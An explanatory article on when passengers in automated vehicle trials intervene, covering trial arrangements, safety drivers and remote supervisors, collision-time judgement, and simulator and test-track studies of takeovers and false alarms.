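# Passenger intervention in automated vehicle trials and when it should be permitted

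## What counts as passenger intervention, and in what kinds of trial?

In an automated vehicle trial, people ride in a car, minibus or shuttle that drives itself for some or all of the journey. The automated driving system is the hardware and software that steer, brake, accelerate and monitor the road. Some of the people aboard are staff, and the most important of them is usually the safety driver, who is trained to supervise the system and can take over with ordinary driving controls. A passenger is anyone aboard without an assigned duty to drive or supervise, such as a commuter on a pilot bus service or a volunteer in a study. Passenger intervention is any attempt by a passenger to change what the vehicle does, from asking for a stop to seizing the steering wheel.

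Suppose a passenger is in the back of a trial car travelling at 30 mph along a suburban high street. A van is stopped in the lane ahead, the car does not slow, and the passenger judges that it will hit the van in two seconds. The van is then about 27 metres away. Braking hard on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 13 metres to stop, so the brakes must come on within roughly one second to avoid a collision. The passenger cannot tell from the back seat whether the automated driving system has detected the van and is about to brake, or whether the safety driver already has a foot over the pedal. At 5 mph, the car would travel only four and a half metres in two seconds and need less than half a metre to stop, so the passenger would have about 1.8 seconds to act. Any collision would also happen at little more than walking pace.

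Both speeds come from the routes of two London trials for which TRL, a British transport research company, wrote safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a trial is acceptably safe. The route in *StreetWise* (2019) runs between Croydon and Bromley and has a maximum speed of 30 mph throughout. The route in *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019), at the Royal Arsenal development in Greenwich, has a maximum of 5 mph.

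### Who should be watching the road

The usual vocabulary for dividing the work between human and machine comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the latest edition of an engineering document that sorts vehicle automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2 the technology only supports a driver, who must supervise it continually. At Level 3 the system drives under defined conditions, but a human must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 it drives under defined conditions and no human needs to drive to keep the risk down. Level 5 extends that to all conditions in which humans can drive. (SAE International warns that these short descriptors are not the definitions themselves.)

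For a passenger, the line between Levels 3 and 4 matters most. A Level 3 system relies on what SAE calls a fallback-ready user. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary that draws on SAE's 2021 edition, describes someone who is qualified and able to drive and who will respond to the system's requests and to evident failures. DDT stands for dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving. A passenger has no such role. FAME's *Passenger* (2025) gives the example of a person in the driver's seat of a car with a Level 4 motorway feature, who is a driver before switching it on, a passenger while it runs, and a driver again on leaving the motorway, even though the seat and steering wheel stay the same throughout.

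SAE International also assigns roles according to the system's design rather than anyone's conduct. A driver who ignores the road is still the driver, and by the same reasoning a passenger who watches the road intently does not become a supervisor, even if that passenger is the first person aboard to notice the van.

In a trial, the level of automation doesn't reliably show whether a person is supervising the vehicle. The UK government's *Code of Practice* for automated vehicle trialling, last updated in November 2023, allows organisations to test any level of technology on public roads, but requires a safety driver or safety operator who is ready and able to override the vehicle. That person should monitor both the traffic and the vehicle's systems, and should be able to resume control even without a request from the system. TfL, London's transport authority, refers organisations running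 trials in the capital to the same requirement. A passenger in a British Level 4 trial is therefore in a vehicle that a person must supervise, even though the finished design needs no human supervisor.

The supervisor may be in a driver's seat, elsewhere in the vehicle or outside it. The Code distinguishes a safety driver, who can control speed and direction, from a safety operator, who may oversee a vehicle with no driver's seat. On a shuttle, the operator is an attendant with stop buttons and sometimes a hand-held controller. A remote supervisor monitors the vehicle from outside, talks to passengers and sometimes sends the vehicle instructions.

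### Five forms of intervention

A passenger's intervention should be compared with a trained driver's takeover. The UK government expects safety drivers on public roads to hold the right licence, know the system's limits, have a full view of the road ahead, stay alert throughout and train specifically in switching from automated to manual driving. Darwin CAV's *What's it like to operate an autonomous passenger vehicle?*, an account from a British shuttle project, describes how an operator who notices something unexpected first predicts how the shuttle will react, then whether they will need to respond to that reaction. A passenger on a first ride has no experience on which to base these predictions.

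Passengers can intervene in five ways, ordered here from mildest to most drastic according to how much each leaves to somebody else's judgement.

A passenger can intervene by speaking to staff, for example by shouting a warning, and the safety driver then decides what to do. StreetWise already had someone in a similar role, a test engineer in the front passenger seat who monitored the automated driving system and would tell the safety driver to disengage it if something was wrong. Unlike a takeover, a warning supplies information without transferring control. It still carries risk, because a scream from the back seat distracts the safety driver, and TRL counts driver distraction among the trial's main hazards.

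**Calling a remote supervisor.** The person who answers may have less power than the passenger imagines. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* distinguishes remote assistance, in which someone sends information or advice to a driverless vehicle that cannot handle a situation alone, from remote driving, in which someone brakes, steers and accelerates. TRL's *Remote operation of CAVs* makes much the same distinction. An assistant who can only advise the vehicle cannot take over. Even a remote driver has to take the call, understand it and cope with any delay on the link, which takes more than one second. A call is better suited to less urgent problems, such as a vehicle that has halted across a junction. Remote assistance is becoming a recognised job, and in August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, published guidance on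 training, assessing and qualifying remote assistants (AVSC, 2026).

In an **emergency stop request**, the passenger commands the vehicle to stop immediately, and the automated driving system carries out the command while still steering and watching traffic. The passenger decides when to stop and the system decides how, whereas a safety driver who takes over decides both and can also choose to steer round an obstacle. This kind of request appears in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019). AVSC has recommended that passengers in fleet-managed Level 4 and 5 vehicles have some means of intervening in situations they perceive as emergencies, whether or not they are right. An emergency stop request differs from a minimal risk manoeuvre, which the system begins on its own when it has failed or when nobody has answered its request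 for a human driver. The design of the passenger's control determines how fast and where the vehicle stops.

**Taking the controls** means physically steering, braking or accelerating in place of the automated driving system. Of all passenger interventions, it looks the most like a trained takeover, though in some ways it is the least like one. According to SAE's table of roles, as set out in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 3 system disengages immediately at the driver's request. If a vehicle treats a tug on the wheel as such a request, a passenger who tugs it disengages the system rather than correcting it. Whoever is holding the wheel must then do all the driving, possibly from the wrong seat and with about a second to act. Whether this would happen in a given trial car depends on its override methods. StreetWise had several, which TRL does not list. If turning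 the wheel or pressing the brake was among them, the car would have needed additional sensing to distinguish the safety driver's hand or foot from anyone else's.

**Opening a door or leaving the vehicle** has no counterpart in a safety driver's takeover, since a safety driver's job is to stay. Leaving does not prevent a crash, it exposes the passenger to traffic, and nobody else can undo it. It is a realistic option mostly after the vehicle has stopped. In March 2026 more than a hundred robotaxis of Apollo Go, the service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped suddenly in the streets of Wuhan. According to ABC Color's *China regulará los vehículos autónomos para garantizar que operen con seguridad* (2026), a system error caused the stoppage, and some passengers were temporarily stuck, though nobody was hurt. Apollo Go is a commercial service, not a trial, but a trial passenger could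 face the same choice between sitting in a stationary car and stepping out among moving ones. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium suggested that a vehicle which has made an emergency stop might warn its passengers, by text or audio, that other vehicles could be passing close by.

### Six trial arrangements

Which of these acts a passenger can perform depends on the vehicle and who else is in it. Most trials use one of six arrangements. The table shows the typical layout of each, but individual trials vary.

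| Arrangement | Who can act for the trial | With what controls | What a passenger can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed track with a safety driver | Safety driver | Ordinary driving controls | Staff, by voice; the wheel, from a front seat; doors |
| Research participant in the driver's seat | A staff member beside the participant or outside the vehicle | Second set of controls, stop control or remote link | Steering wheel and pedals, live or disconnected; doors |
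| Public-road car with a safety driver and passengers | Safety driver, on the advice of other staff aboard | Ordinary driving controls and other override methods | Staff, by voice; doors; the wheel only by leaning past staff |
| Shuttle with an attendant | Attendant, sometimes with a remote supervisor | Stop buttons, sometimes a hand-held controller | Attendant, by voice; any stop button in the cabin; doors |
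| Driverless car that still has a steering wheel | Remote supervisor | Instructions to the vehicle, or remote driving | Call and stop controls, if the car has them; the wheel; doors |
| Driverless vehicle with no driving controls | Remote supervisor | Instructions to the vehicle, or remote driving | Call and stop controls, if the vehicle has them; doors |

Closed-track trials fall outside the main scope of the British Code, which the UK government wrote for roads and other places open to the public. Developers normally test a system on a track first. FiveAI, which developed the StreetWise cars, tested on-road scenarios at Millbrook Proving Ground before adding any new feature, and then drove on public roads without passengers. A track has no ordinary traffic, so a passenger who stops the vehicle suddenly will not surprise a driver behind.

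Whether a participant in the driver's seat counts as a passenger depends on their assigned duties. If the experimenters have asked the participant to take over when the system requests it, the participant is a fallback-ready user, and their behaviour is only indirect evidence about passengers. A participant with no such duty is a passenger, even with a steering wheel within reach. On a British public road, somebody else would normally have to be the safety driver, because the Code requires a safety driver to have training, a suitable licence and the trialling organisation's authority.

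StreetWise and Greenwich both carried passengers in cars on public roads with a safety driver, and they show how much trials with this arrangement can differ. StreetWise used five-seat Ford Mondeo hybrids on a route of about seven miles in each direction, mostly on single-carriageway urban roads. The safety driver and test engineer sat in front, which left at most three back seats for passengers. FiveAI and TRL drew the participants from a closed recruitment pool, and every participant had to attend a safety briefing.

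The Greenwich vehicle was a seven-seat electric Nissan on a route of less than a mile, on roads owned by the development but used by the public. The safety driver sat at the wheel and had the only driving controls. A steward in the next seat recorded incidents and near misses, and a software engineer in a rear seat monitored the vehicle's systems. One or more marshals stood along the route to report hazards. In the first phase, the vehicle was to run without passengers. If that went well, members of the public would get on and off at marked stops in the second phase. With three staff on board, the vehicle had room for four passengers.

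Passengers had no part in deciding when to suspend or abort an automated session in either trial. TRL gave that decision to the safety driver, software engineer and steward at Greenwich, using criteria fixed in advance, and to the safety driver and test engineer in StreetWise. In both trials, a passenger would have had to reach past two employees to take the wheel. The key risks that TRL published for the trials do not include passenger interference, such as a frightened person grabbing the controls. The StreetWise list includes a passenger falling ill and the hazards of getting in and out, and the Greenwich security assessment covered a saboteur with physical access to the vehicle. Both published safety cases are abridged, so the full risk assessments may go further.

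Pilot passenger services are also trials, and their passengers may have had no briefing. The MultiCAV project ran an automated bus with a safety operator around Milton Park in Oxfordshire and later to Didcot railway station, mostly for regular bus users. UWE Bristol's *The MultiCAV Autonomous Bus Services* reports that the project fitted an indicator panel to show passengers whether the automated system or the human was driving. Without one, a passenger who dislikes how the bus is approaching a junction does not know whether the system or the operator is responsible.

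Shuttles have no steering wheel but still carry a member of staff. The Darwin operators had a hand-held controller and an on-board emergency stop button and, unlike a bus driver in traffic, were free to talk to passengers. An attendant may be responsible for a fair number of people. *Study to probe safety of automated shuttles in urban areas* (Deniz, 2025) gives a capacity of 14 for the SCALE project's shuttles in Solihull and Coventry. The UK government accepts a safety operator whose only control is an emergency stop, provided the vehicle stays off public roads and travels at no more than 15 mph. An attendant with only that control can halt a shuttle but cannot reverse it out of the way. This limitation bears on the Las Vegas shuttle collision of 2017, in which a lorry backed into a stationary shuttle.

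In the two driverless arrangements, nobody aboard has a duty to act. A British trial would still need a safety operator outside the vehicle, so the remote supervisor must be able to override the vehicle, not just advise it. If the car keeps its steering wheel, a passenger in the front can take hold of it with no employee there to stop them, and the effect depends on whether the developer has left the wheel active. If there are no driving controls, a passenger who sees the van can request a stop, provided the developer has included that function. Otherwise the passenger can only make a call, which will take longer than two seconds to answer.

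## Why do passengers think a crash is coming and try to stop it?

A passenger who sees a stopped van from the back of a trial car has to judge how soon the car will reach it and whether the car is behaving normally. The passenger then has to choose whether to shout, press a stop button or lunge for the wheel. Psychologists have studied these judgements mostly in people sitting in a driver's seat. The direct evidence on passengers comes from rides in a slow shuttle in Berlin, a virtual-reality experiment with groups of three, and the passengers in a Nottingham simulator study.

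### Judging the time left

*Time-to-collision judgments under realistic driving conditions* defines time to collision as the time before impact if prevailing conditions continue. It equals the distance divided by the closing speed. A passenger knows neither figure but can, in principle, work out the time by dividing the angle a vehicle ahead takes up in their view by the rate at which that angle is growing. For example, a van two metres wide takes up about 2 degrees when it is four seconds away, and the angle is growing by about half a degree per second. When the van is two seconds away, it takes up about 4 degrees, and the angle is growing by about 2 degrees per second.

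Each time the seconds left before a collision halve, the image of the approaching vehicle doubles in size and grows four times as fast. A van that hardly seemed to be getting closer therefore appears to rush at the car in the last two seconds. A passenger who looks up from a phone at that moment sees only the fastest part of the approach.

People also make systematic errors when estimating when a collision will happen. According to *Two's a Crowd* (2025), a conference abstract, earlier studies found that people expect large, distant objects to arrive sooner than small, near ones. A passenger might therefore fear an oncoming lorry and overlook a nearer cyclist. Researchers usually test such estimates on drivers, but a passenger in the back may see the road only between two headrests. In the test-track study that supplied the definition above, for example, researchers blocked the view of 51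 drivers several seconds before they would have hit the vehicle ahead and asked them to press a button when they felt the collision would have happened. It is also uncertain how riding in an automated vehicle affects the estimates. *The effects of automation level and takeover lead time on time-to-collision judgments* (Wilson and Lei, 2025) describes the effect of automation on basic visual processing as understudied.

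Even a perfect estimate can produce a false alarm, because it only holds if the car does not brake.

### Comparing the car with a human driver

Passengers can still compare the car with the drivers they know. Suppose those drivers usually brake at about 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary. They would need about 30 metres to stop from 30 mph, so they would already be braking with the van 27 metres ahead. By that standard, the passenger is right that the trial car is late to brake. But the car can still avoid the van by braking hard, so late braking alone does not mean the system has failed to detect the van.

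Tesla users describe similar mismatches from the driver's seat. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 people who used Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which a driver must supervise throughout. They searched the transcripts for mentions of a driving task, such as braking or changing lanes, close to words about safety or trust, then judged whether the car had done what the person wanted. It had not in any of the 37 remarks about feeling unsafe, 21 of which concerned braking. The method partly guarantees that unanimous result, since people explaining why they felt unsafe will tend to mention something the car did wrong. The remarks do at least show that braking bothers people most.

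An experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute shows what people do about such mismatches when they have working controls. For *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) put 23 of the institute's own researchers in the driver's seat of a simulator. The simulated car, which had Level 3 automation, drove at 40 km/h along a residential street with one lane in each direction until it came to a stopped vehicle and had to use the oncoming lane to get past. If the next oncoming vehicle was about 400 metres away, the car slowed and overtook without stopping. If the gap was about 266 or 33 metres, it stopped and waited for the oncoming lane to clear.

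The experimenters also varied whether the stopped vehicle blocked all or half of the lane, and whether a human-driven car was ahead. That made 12 versions of the scene, and every participant went through all of them. The experimenters told participants that the system would not ask them to take over, but that they could if they felt unsafe or disagreed with it. They did not mention that the system could handle every version without help.

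Participants took over in 57 of the 276 overtakes, 34 times with an oncoming vehicle in the distance, 15 times with one nearby, and 8 times with the road effectively clear. Each condition accounted for 92 overtakes, so people took over more than twice as often with a distant vehicle as with a near one. Many drivers would overtake with an oncoming vehicle 266 metres away, but anyone would wait, as the automated car did, when oncoming traffic is close. In some versions, a human-driven car ahead overtook at full speed despite the distant vehicle while the automated car stayed behind, but seeing this made little difference. Participants facing a distant vehicle took over 16 times with a car ahead and 18 times without one.

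More than half of the takeovers happened as the car approached the stopped vehicle, and about a third as it moved into the oncoming lane. Participants complained that the car braked too hard, too early or too gently, and that it changed lanes too slowly. Some took over because they thought it had left too much or too little space behind the stopped vehicle. Most of those who took over, or wanted to, had expected the car to overtake.

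Muslim and colleagues conclude that people took over because they perceived the system's performance as unsafe, and then carried out the same manoeuvre by hand. This explanation fits only some of the evidence. Of the 23 participants, 12 expressed confidence in the system and another 9 felt generally safe despite particular worries, while several comments were about slowness. Some of the 57 takeovers look more like impatience than fear of a crash, so the count probably overestimates how often people expected a collision. It also underestimates how often they were uneasy, because participants said they had wanted to intervene in another 108 overtakes but had not done so, even with permission and working pedals. Every participant was an expert sitting in a driver's seat, so these figures cannot be used to predict how often an ordinary passenger would intervene.

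### Not knowing what the system has detected

Participants' doubt that the system had detected the distant vehicle best explains the Japanese pattern. They could not tell from the car's behaviour, because a car waiting for oncoming traffic behaves the same as one that has simply stopped. Once the car started to move out, anyone who could see a vehicle coming had to trust that the system had detected it too.

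Passengers have the same doubt. *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) describes 62 rides with 119 people around an office campus in Berlin. The shuttle averaged 10 km/h and shared the road with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The riders were keen, having been recruited from earlier car-sharing and electric-vehicle projects and from a meetup group for people who wanted to ride in an automated vehicle. One rider said, "I have no idea of what the shuttle is seeing." Another, unsure why the shuttle was ringing its bell, wondered whether there was a child in the street.

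Riders worried more about other road users than about themselves. On a scale from 1 (not at all worried) to 6 (extremely worried), they averaged 2.57 for other road users and 1.68 for their own safety. One rider became nervous after making eye contact with a couple crossing in front, because neither the rider nor the couple knew whether the shuttle would stop. Passengers may intervene to protect a pedestrian even when they feel safe themselves, especially in a slow vehicle.

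Several Berlin riders wanted a screen showing what the shuttle had detected, but such a screen could also alarm passengers. The Japanese simulator had a dashboard display of surrounding traffic, and some participants complained that it had failed to show oncoming vehicles. A passenger who sees a car through the windscreen but not on the display is likely to conclude that the system has missed it, even if only the display is at fault.

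### Riding without control

The Tesla interviews show why people who can reach the pedals can tolerate driving that would alarm a passenger. In 13 remarks, users said they felt safe even though the car had not done what they wanted, some because they could override it immediately. One kept a foot almost constantly on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. Suryana and colleagues report that another pressed the brake if the car was slowing too late for a stop sign. A passenger in the back can do neither, and if the car brakes late, they have to rely on somebody else to act.

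In *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, Horswill and McKenna showed 96 drivers video simulations of traffic and asked half to imagine they were driving and half to imagine they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds. Horswill and McKenna suggest that an illusion of control may explain this, meaning that people feel safer when they think they are in charge, whether or not they are. By the same reasoning, passengers in a trial car may feel it is going too fast at a speed they would happily drive themselves.

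The two groups did not differ significantly in following distance, in the gaps they would accept in traffic or in overtaking, so the experiment does not support the broader claim that passengers want more caution in everything. It also measured the preferences of people watching a video rather than fear in a moving car.

People also differ in how much they want control. Hammond and Horswill, in *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour*, found that drivers who scored high on a questionnaire measuring this desire intended to drive faster and would pull out into smaller gaps. The study does not show whether these people are also the most restless passengers, because all its participants judged the traffic as drivers.

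A passenger's sense of safety also depends on whether any human has control. *When Three Share the Ride* (2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment with 36 licensed drivers aged 18 to 30, in groups of three. None had ridden in an automated vehicle. Each group took four ten-minute rides, two in an automated car and two with one of the three at the wheel. One ride of each kind was calm, with a routine exit from a motorway, and the other included a roadblock and an overturned car. Whenever participants lost trust in the car or driver, they held down a trigger on a hand controller, which did not stop the car.

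Passengers rated their trust at 4.60 out of 7 on the human-driven rides and 3.90 on the automated rides. They had no controls on either ride, and the human driver was another volunteer rather than a trained professional. Having a person drive seems to have been enough to reassure them.

Oddly, participants held the trigger longest on the calm automated ride, for an average of 5.6 per cent of the time, or about 33 seconds. They held it for about 15 seconds on the automated ride with hazards, and for less than 10 on the two human-driven rides. The researchers suggest that people on a calm ride had more attention to spare for checking and questioning what the car did. Alternatively, the simulation itself may have caused the distrust, since the car did not use its indicators, there was no other traffic, and some groups thought the car was driving in circles. The researchers had not recorded the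 car's movements, so they could not match the presses to what it was doing. Losing trust is also a much weaker reaction than expecting a crash. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that passengers will only be uneasy near obvious hazards.

### Acting from a driver's habit

Someone who believes a crash is coming has little time to choose a response and may fall back on a practised one. In the Japanese simulator, participants could switch off the automation with a button on the steering wheel, but all 57 takeovers involved the brake pedal and the steering wheel instead. The participants were licensed drivers, and in their hurry they evidently used the controls they use every day. Habit isn't the only explanation, though, since anyone who wanted to finish the overtake had to steer anyway.

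In an Austrian field test reported in *Want a Ride?*, Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024) put 12 people in the driver's seat of a research vehicle on a campus test lane with no other cars. A researcher sat beside them and a technical supervisor sat in the back with an override. While the car drove itself, participants read, drank, used a phone or watched the surroundings. One braked for a pedestrian near a crossing, although the car would have slowed anyway. Another corrected the steering when the car drifted towards an obstacle. A participant said, "I behave regularly out of habit."

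The procedure may have kept participants in the habit of reacting like drivers. After each task, they switched off the automation, turned the car round by hand and started the automation again, so they were driving every few minutes. A passenger who has not driven that day would have less reason to react this way.

Del Re and colleagues found no significant link between participants' attitudes to automated driving and whether they intervened. They conclude that attitude surveys may be a poor guide to behaviour in a real vehicle. With only 12 participants and few interventions, the study could have missed all but a very strong link. Still, the result is a reason for trialling organisations not to rely on a questionnaire to screen out passengers who might grab the wheel.

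Passengers who drive are used to braking and steering when they see danger. In the back seat, they can only press a foot against the floor. In the front passenger seat, they can reach the wheel, though nobody practises steering from there. Passengers may make these habitual movements instead of pressing a stop button, which most will never have used in an emergency.

### Companions and staff

Passengers often look to each other to work out whether something is wrong. In the virtual-reality study, 11 of the 12 groups discussed how the automated car was driving, and when one person voiced a doubt, the others quickly added to it. After an unexplained stop, one participant asked, "What's going on? Why did we stop?" Groups sometimes discussed whether to press the trigger, so a press could reflect a shared opinion. People who did not press had sometimes given up, so staff on a pilot bus should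 not assume that quiet passengers are calm.

Companions can also make each other less watchful. In *Two For The Road*, Large, Harvey and colleagues recruited 18 pairs of friends, partners or colleagues for three simulated motorway journeys in a Level 3 car, and analysed 17 of the pairs. One person in each pair was the driver throughout and had to take over to leave at the right exit, while the other sat in the front passenger seat and had no such duty. Passengers read out signs, kept drivers awake and told some of them not to sleep, with one saying, "Even though I can sleep, you can't!"

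On the first journey, however, 5 of the 17 drivers missed the right exit, and some of them had been absorbed in games with their passengers. Two passengers sharing a phone in the back of a trial car could be just as absorbed, and look up only when the van ahead was already close.

Large and colleagues found that passengers' trust in automation rose slightly over the three journeys, from 3.16 to 3.31 on the study's scale, while drivers' trust barely changed. Passengers may find it easier to relax because they have no duty to take over. But overall trust did not differ significantly between the two roles, and the pairs knew each other well, so strangers on a shuttle might behave differently. The study gave passengers no way to intervene.

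The Berlin researchers tried to find out how people behave when they think no staff are supervising. A safety steward had to be aboard, so they introduced the steward as a minute-taker, and an interviewer was aboard too. Passengers pressed the emergency stop button on 28 of the 62 rides and said they did so to see how the shuttle would react.

Nordhoff and colleagues suggest several explanations, including distrust, curiosity and a feeling of responsibility for a vehicle that seemed to have no one in charge. If the last is right, a visible attendant might reduce interventions by relieving passengers of that responsibility. The study could not test this because it had no comparison rides with a steward whom passengers recognised as one. In the Austrian test, people intervened even with one staff member beside them and another holding an override, which suggests that visible staff do not remove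 the urge altogether. But these people were in the driver's seat, where intervening comes more naturally.

### The effect of being in a trial

Instructions probably explain much of the behaviour in these experiments. The Berlin interviewer invited passengers to press the stop button if they wished, the Japanese experimenters told participants they could take over, and the virtual-reality participants were told to hold the trigger whenever they lost trust. People who have just heard that they may act will do so more readily than commuters who fear a fine or an embarrassing stop. A trialling organisation that demonstrates the stop button at a safety briefing gives much the same permission, and should expect some passengers to press it out of curiosity.

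A briefing can also change what passengers expect of the vehicle. As an invented example, suppose a passenger believes that the system fails to detect a stopped vehicle in one encounter in a thousand, and that in one encounter in fifty a working system brakes as late as the one approaching the van. If the car has not braked with two seconds left, the passenger should put the chance of a failure at about 5 per cent. If staff had described the car as a prototype, and this had raised the passenger's estimate of failures to one in a hundred, that chance would be about 34 per cent. A few words before the ride could therefore turn mild concern into alarm without any change in the car's driving.

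A consent form that mentions collisions could have the same effect. It could also reassure people by showing that somebody has thought about the risks and put a trained person in charge. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger, because participants in the Japanese, Austrian, Nottingham and virtual-reality studies all gave consent beforehand, and no study compared different forms or compared a "prototype" with a finished product.

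Passengers can also misread how staff react. A safety driver may routinely move a foot over the brake at every junction, the Greenwich steward might write something down, or the StreetWise test engineer might speak to the safety driver. A passenger on a first ride may take any of these as a sign of danger. A calm safety driver can mislead too, because a driver who has not noticed the van looks just as relaxed as one who knows the car will stop.

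## How often is a frightened passenger right?

A frightened passenger is right if the car would crash unless somebody intervened. Even then, intervening may not help, because the passenger may act too late or cause a different crash. The best evidence on both points comes from experiments with people in the driver's seat of an automated car. In most of these experiments, the car was already responding to the hazard when people intervened. In a Swedish experiment, the car did not respond, and only the driver could prevent a collision.

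### When the car was already responding

The gentlest of these tests took place on a closed highway in Virginia. For *Do you trust me?* (2023), researchers from Virginia Tech and Ford recruited 36 people aged 30 to 75. Participants knew that an experimenter in the back seat had a second set of controls and could take over if necessary. The experimenter actually steered while the car appeared to drive itself, because cars with Level 3 automation were hardly available to researchers. Participants had been told that they didn't need to watch the road in this mode.

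After about two hours on public roads, each participant followed another car round the track at 45 mph. The car in front suddenly braked or swerved, revealing a cardboard box in the lane, and the test car did the other. It started to brake or swerve about 78 metres from the box, at roughly 0.3 g, no harder than firm everyday braking.

Of the 34 people with usable video, 11 reached for the controls and only 2 (6 per cent) took over. With so few participants, the true takeover rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent. The two who did take over pressed the brake 2.3 and 3.0 seconds after the manoeuvre began, and neither hit anything. One steered round the box, perhaps copying the car in front, although the test car would have stopped about 9 metres short of it.

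Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring (2022), in *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving*, studied a much tighter situation, in which the automated car had to brake hard. They ran two simulator studies with 100 participants in total. They first gave participants experience of more or less reliable automation to raise or lower their trust. They also varied the time headway (the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the car's own speed) and the share of the tyres' grip that the braking used.

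Becker and colleagues' *Do you trust me?* reports that these participants took over between 15.7 and 25.5 per cent of the time after another vehicle cut in. They did so more often when they trusted the automation less and when the gap was shorter. Rear-end collisions became more common as the braking used more of the available grip. A likely reason is that when a car is braking near its limit, a driver who takes over and brakes slightly less hard will not stop in time.

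The highest intervention rate comes from a Munich simulator experiment that Karakaya ran with Klaus Bengler and describes in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (2024). Their 56 participants sat in an automated car in the right-hand lane of a motorway. The car twice announced and performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping once in its lane and once on the hard shoulder.

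Nearly two-thirds of participants intervened in one of the two manoeuvres. The average first intervention came after about six seconds, so most people had time to think. They mainly pulled out to the left to overtake the obstacle, but they did not reliably notice traffic coming up in that lane, and four had accidents. The simulated automation made no errors, so the car would have stopped safely without their intervention.

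The experimenters also tried to prevent interventions in one group by disabling the pedals and making the steering wheel very hard to turn. But people in that group forced the wheel round, intervened about as often as the others, and had more accidents and dangerous moments in total.

Karakaya concludes that the simulator participants intervened mainly because they wanted the car to do something else, not because they feared a crash. In an earlier survey, he and his colleagues showed 49 people videos of such manoeuvres and found that they preferred changing lanes to stopping. A needless swerve into traffic is equally dangerous, though, whether the person was frightened or impatient.

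In *Do you trust me?*, Roche, Becker and Thüring (2022) had 60 participants take over in the middle of a critical lane change in a simulator. They tended to leave the lane unsafely or hit an obstacle. Participants had to intervene, so the experiment cannot show how many would have chosen to. It does show how badly a takeover can go for a licensed driver with a wheel and pedals, who is far better placed to intervene than a passenger leaning across from the next seat.

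### When the car did nothing

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues studied the opposite mistake in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021). On a test track near Gothenburg, 76 people supervised an automated Volvo for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. As in Virginia, someone in the back seat was really driving. The researchers had warned participants that the system had limitations, such as in handling objects in the lane, and that they would have to intervene. The car in front then changed lanes and revealed either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres, or roughly three seconds, ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

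Twenty-one of the 76 participants hit the object. Nearly everyone had their eyes on the road for the last two seconds, including most of those who crashed. Of those who crashed, a third never touched the wheel, about half never steered and none braked. Requiring participants to keep their hands on the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 under that rule crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

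Trust made a large difference. When Pipkorn and colleagues asked participants afterwards how far they had trusted the automation to deal with the object, 46 reported high trust and 26 low trust. All 21 crashes happened to people in the high-trust group. The ratings are imperfect evidence, because someone who has just driven into an obstacle without reacting has good reason to say they trusted the car. But people with low trust also started steering earlier, typically 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for those with high trust.

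Distraction makes such failures more common. In a TU Dresden (2022) experiment that staged critical situations, between 58 and 89 per cent of takeovers failed, depending on the situation, when people were busy with another activity and the vehicle gave no warning. Some people who were not busy also had serious difficulty. A passenger looking at a phone is just as distracted and has not agreed to watch the road.

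### Why the results differ

People in Munich took over needlessly, while people in Gothenburg failed to take over when they should have. Trust helps explain both errors. Low trust made needless takeovers more likely in the Becker studies, and it was associated with avoiding the crash in Gothenburg. A wary passenger is therefore more likely to notice when the trial car is about to hit a van, but also more likely to raise the alarm about a van the car would have avoided. An organisation that selected only calm passengers for its trials would get fewer false alarms but more missed failures.

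The harshness of the manoeuvre matters too. *Do you trust me?* attributes its low intervention rate partly to gentle braking and a longer gap. It gives the gap to the box as 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.05 to 0.31 seconds to the vehicle ahead in the Becker studies. The actual gap in Virginia seems to have been even longer, since a car at 45 mph takes nearly four seconds to cover 78 metres.

Participants also had different reasons to act in the two situations. A minimal risk manoeuvre ends the journey, perhaps in a live traffic lane, so passengers who want to get home have a reason to take over. Avoiding a box takes a few seconds, and the journey can then continue.

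The simulators may also have encouraged intervention, because nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash. On the two test tracks, the person in the back seat may have discouraged it. The Virginia participants knew that a human could take over, much as passengers in a trial car know there is a safety driver.

None of these experiments tested passengers. Their participants had a clear view, working controls and a driver's habits, and the Swedish participants also had an explicit duty to supervise. A passenger in the back would probably notice a hazard later and have fewer ways to respond, but might shout more readily because shouting takes little effort. The percentages therefore cannot be used to predict how often trial passengers will intervene.

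### How many alarms would be real?

The experimenters decided in advance whether the car would fail, so their results do not show how often passengers on ordinary rides are right to be frightened. That depends heavily on how rare real failures are. The following calculation illustrates this, using only invented inputs.

Suppose that a mature service has one real imminent crash, meaning one that the automated driving system will not avoid, in every 100,000 trips, and that passengers notice 80 per cent of these. On one trip in 200, something harmless convinces a passenger that a crash is coming. For an early prototype, suppose that there is one real imminent crash in every 100 trips and one false alarm in every 10.

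| | Mature service, per million trips | Early prototype, per thousand trips |
|---|---|---|
| Real imminent crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Real ones that passengers notice | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless frights | 5,000 | 100 |
| All alarms | 5,008 | 108 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.16% | 7.4% |

About one alarm in 626 is real in the mature service, compared with about one in 14 in the prototype. Prototype passengers are frightened twenty times as often, but real crashes are a thousand times as common, so each alarm deserves far more attention, even though more than nine in ten are false.

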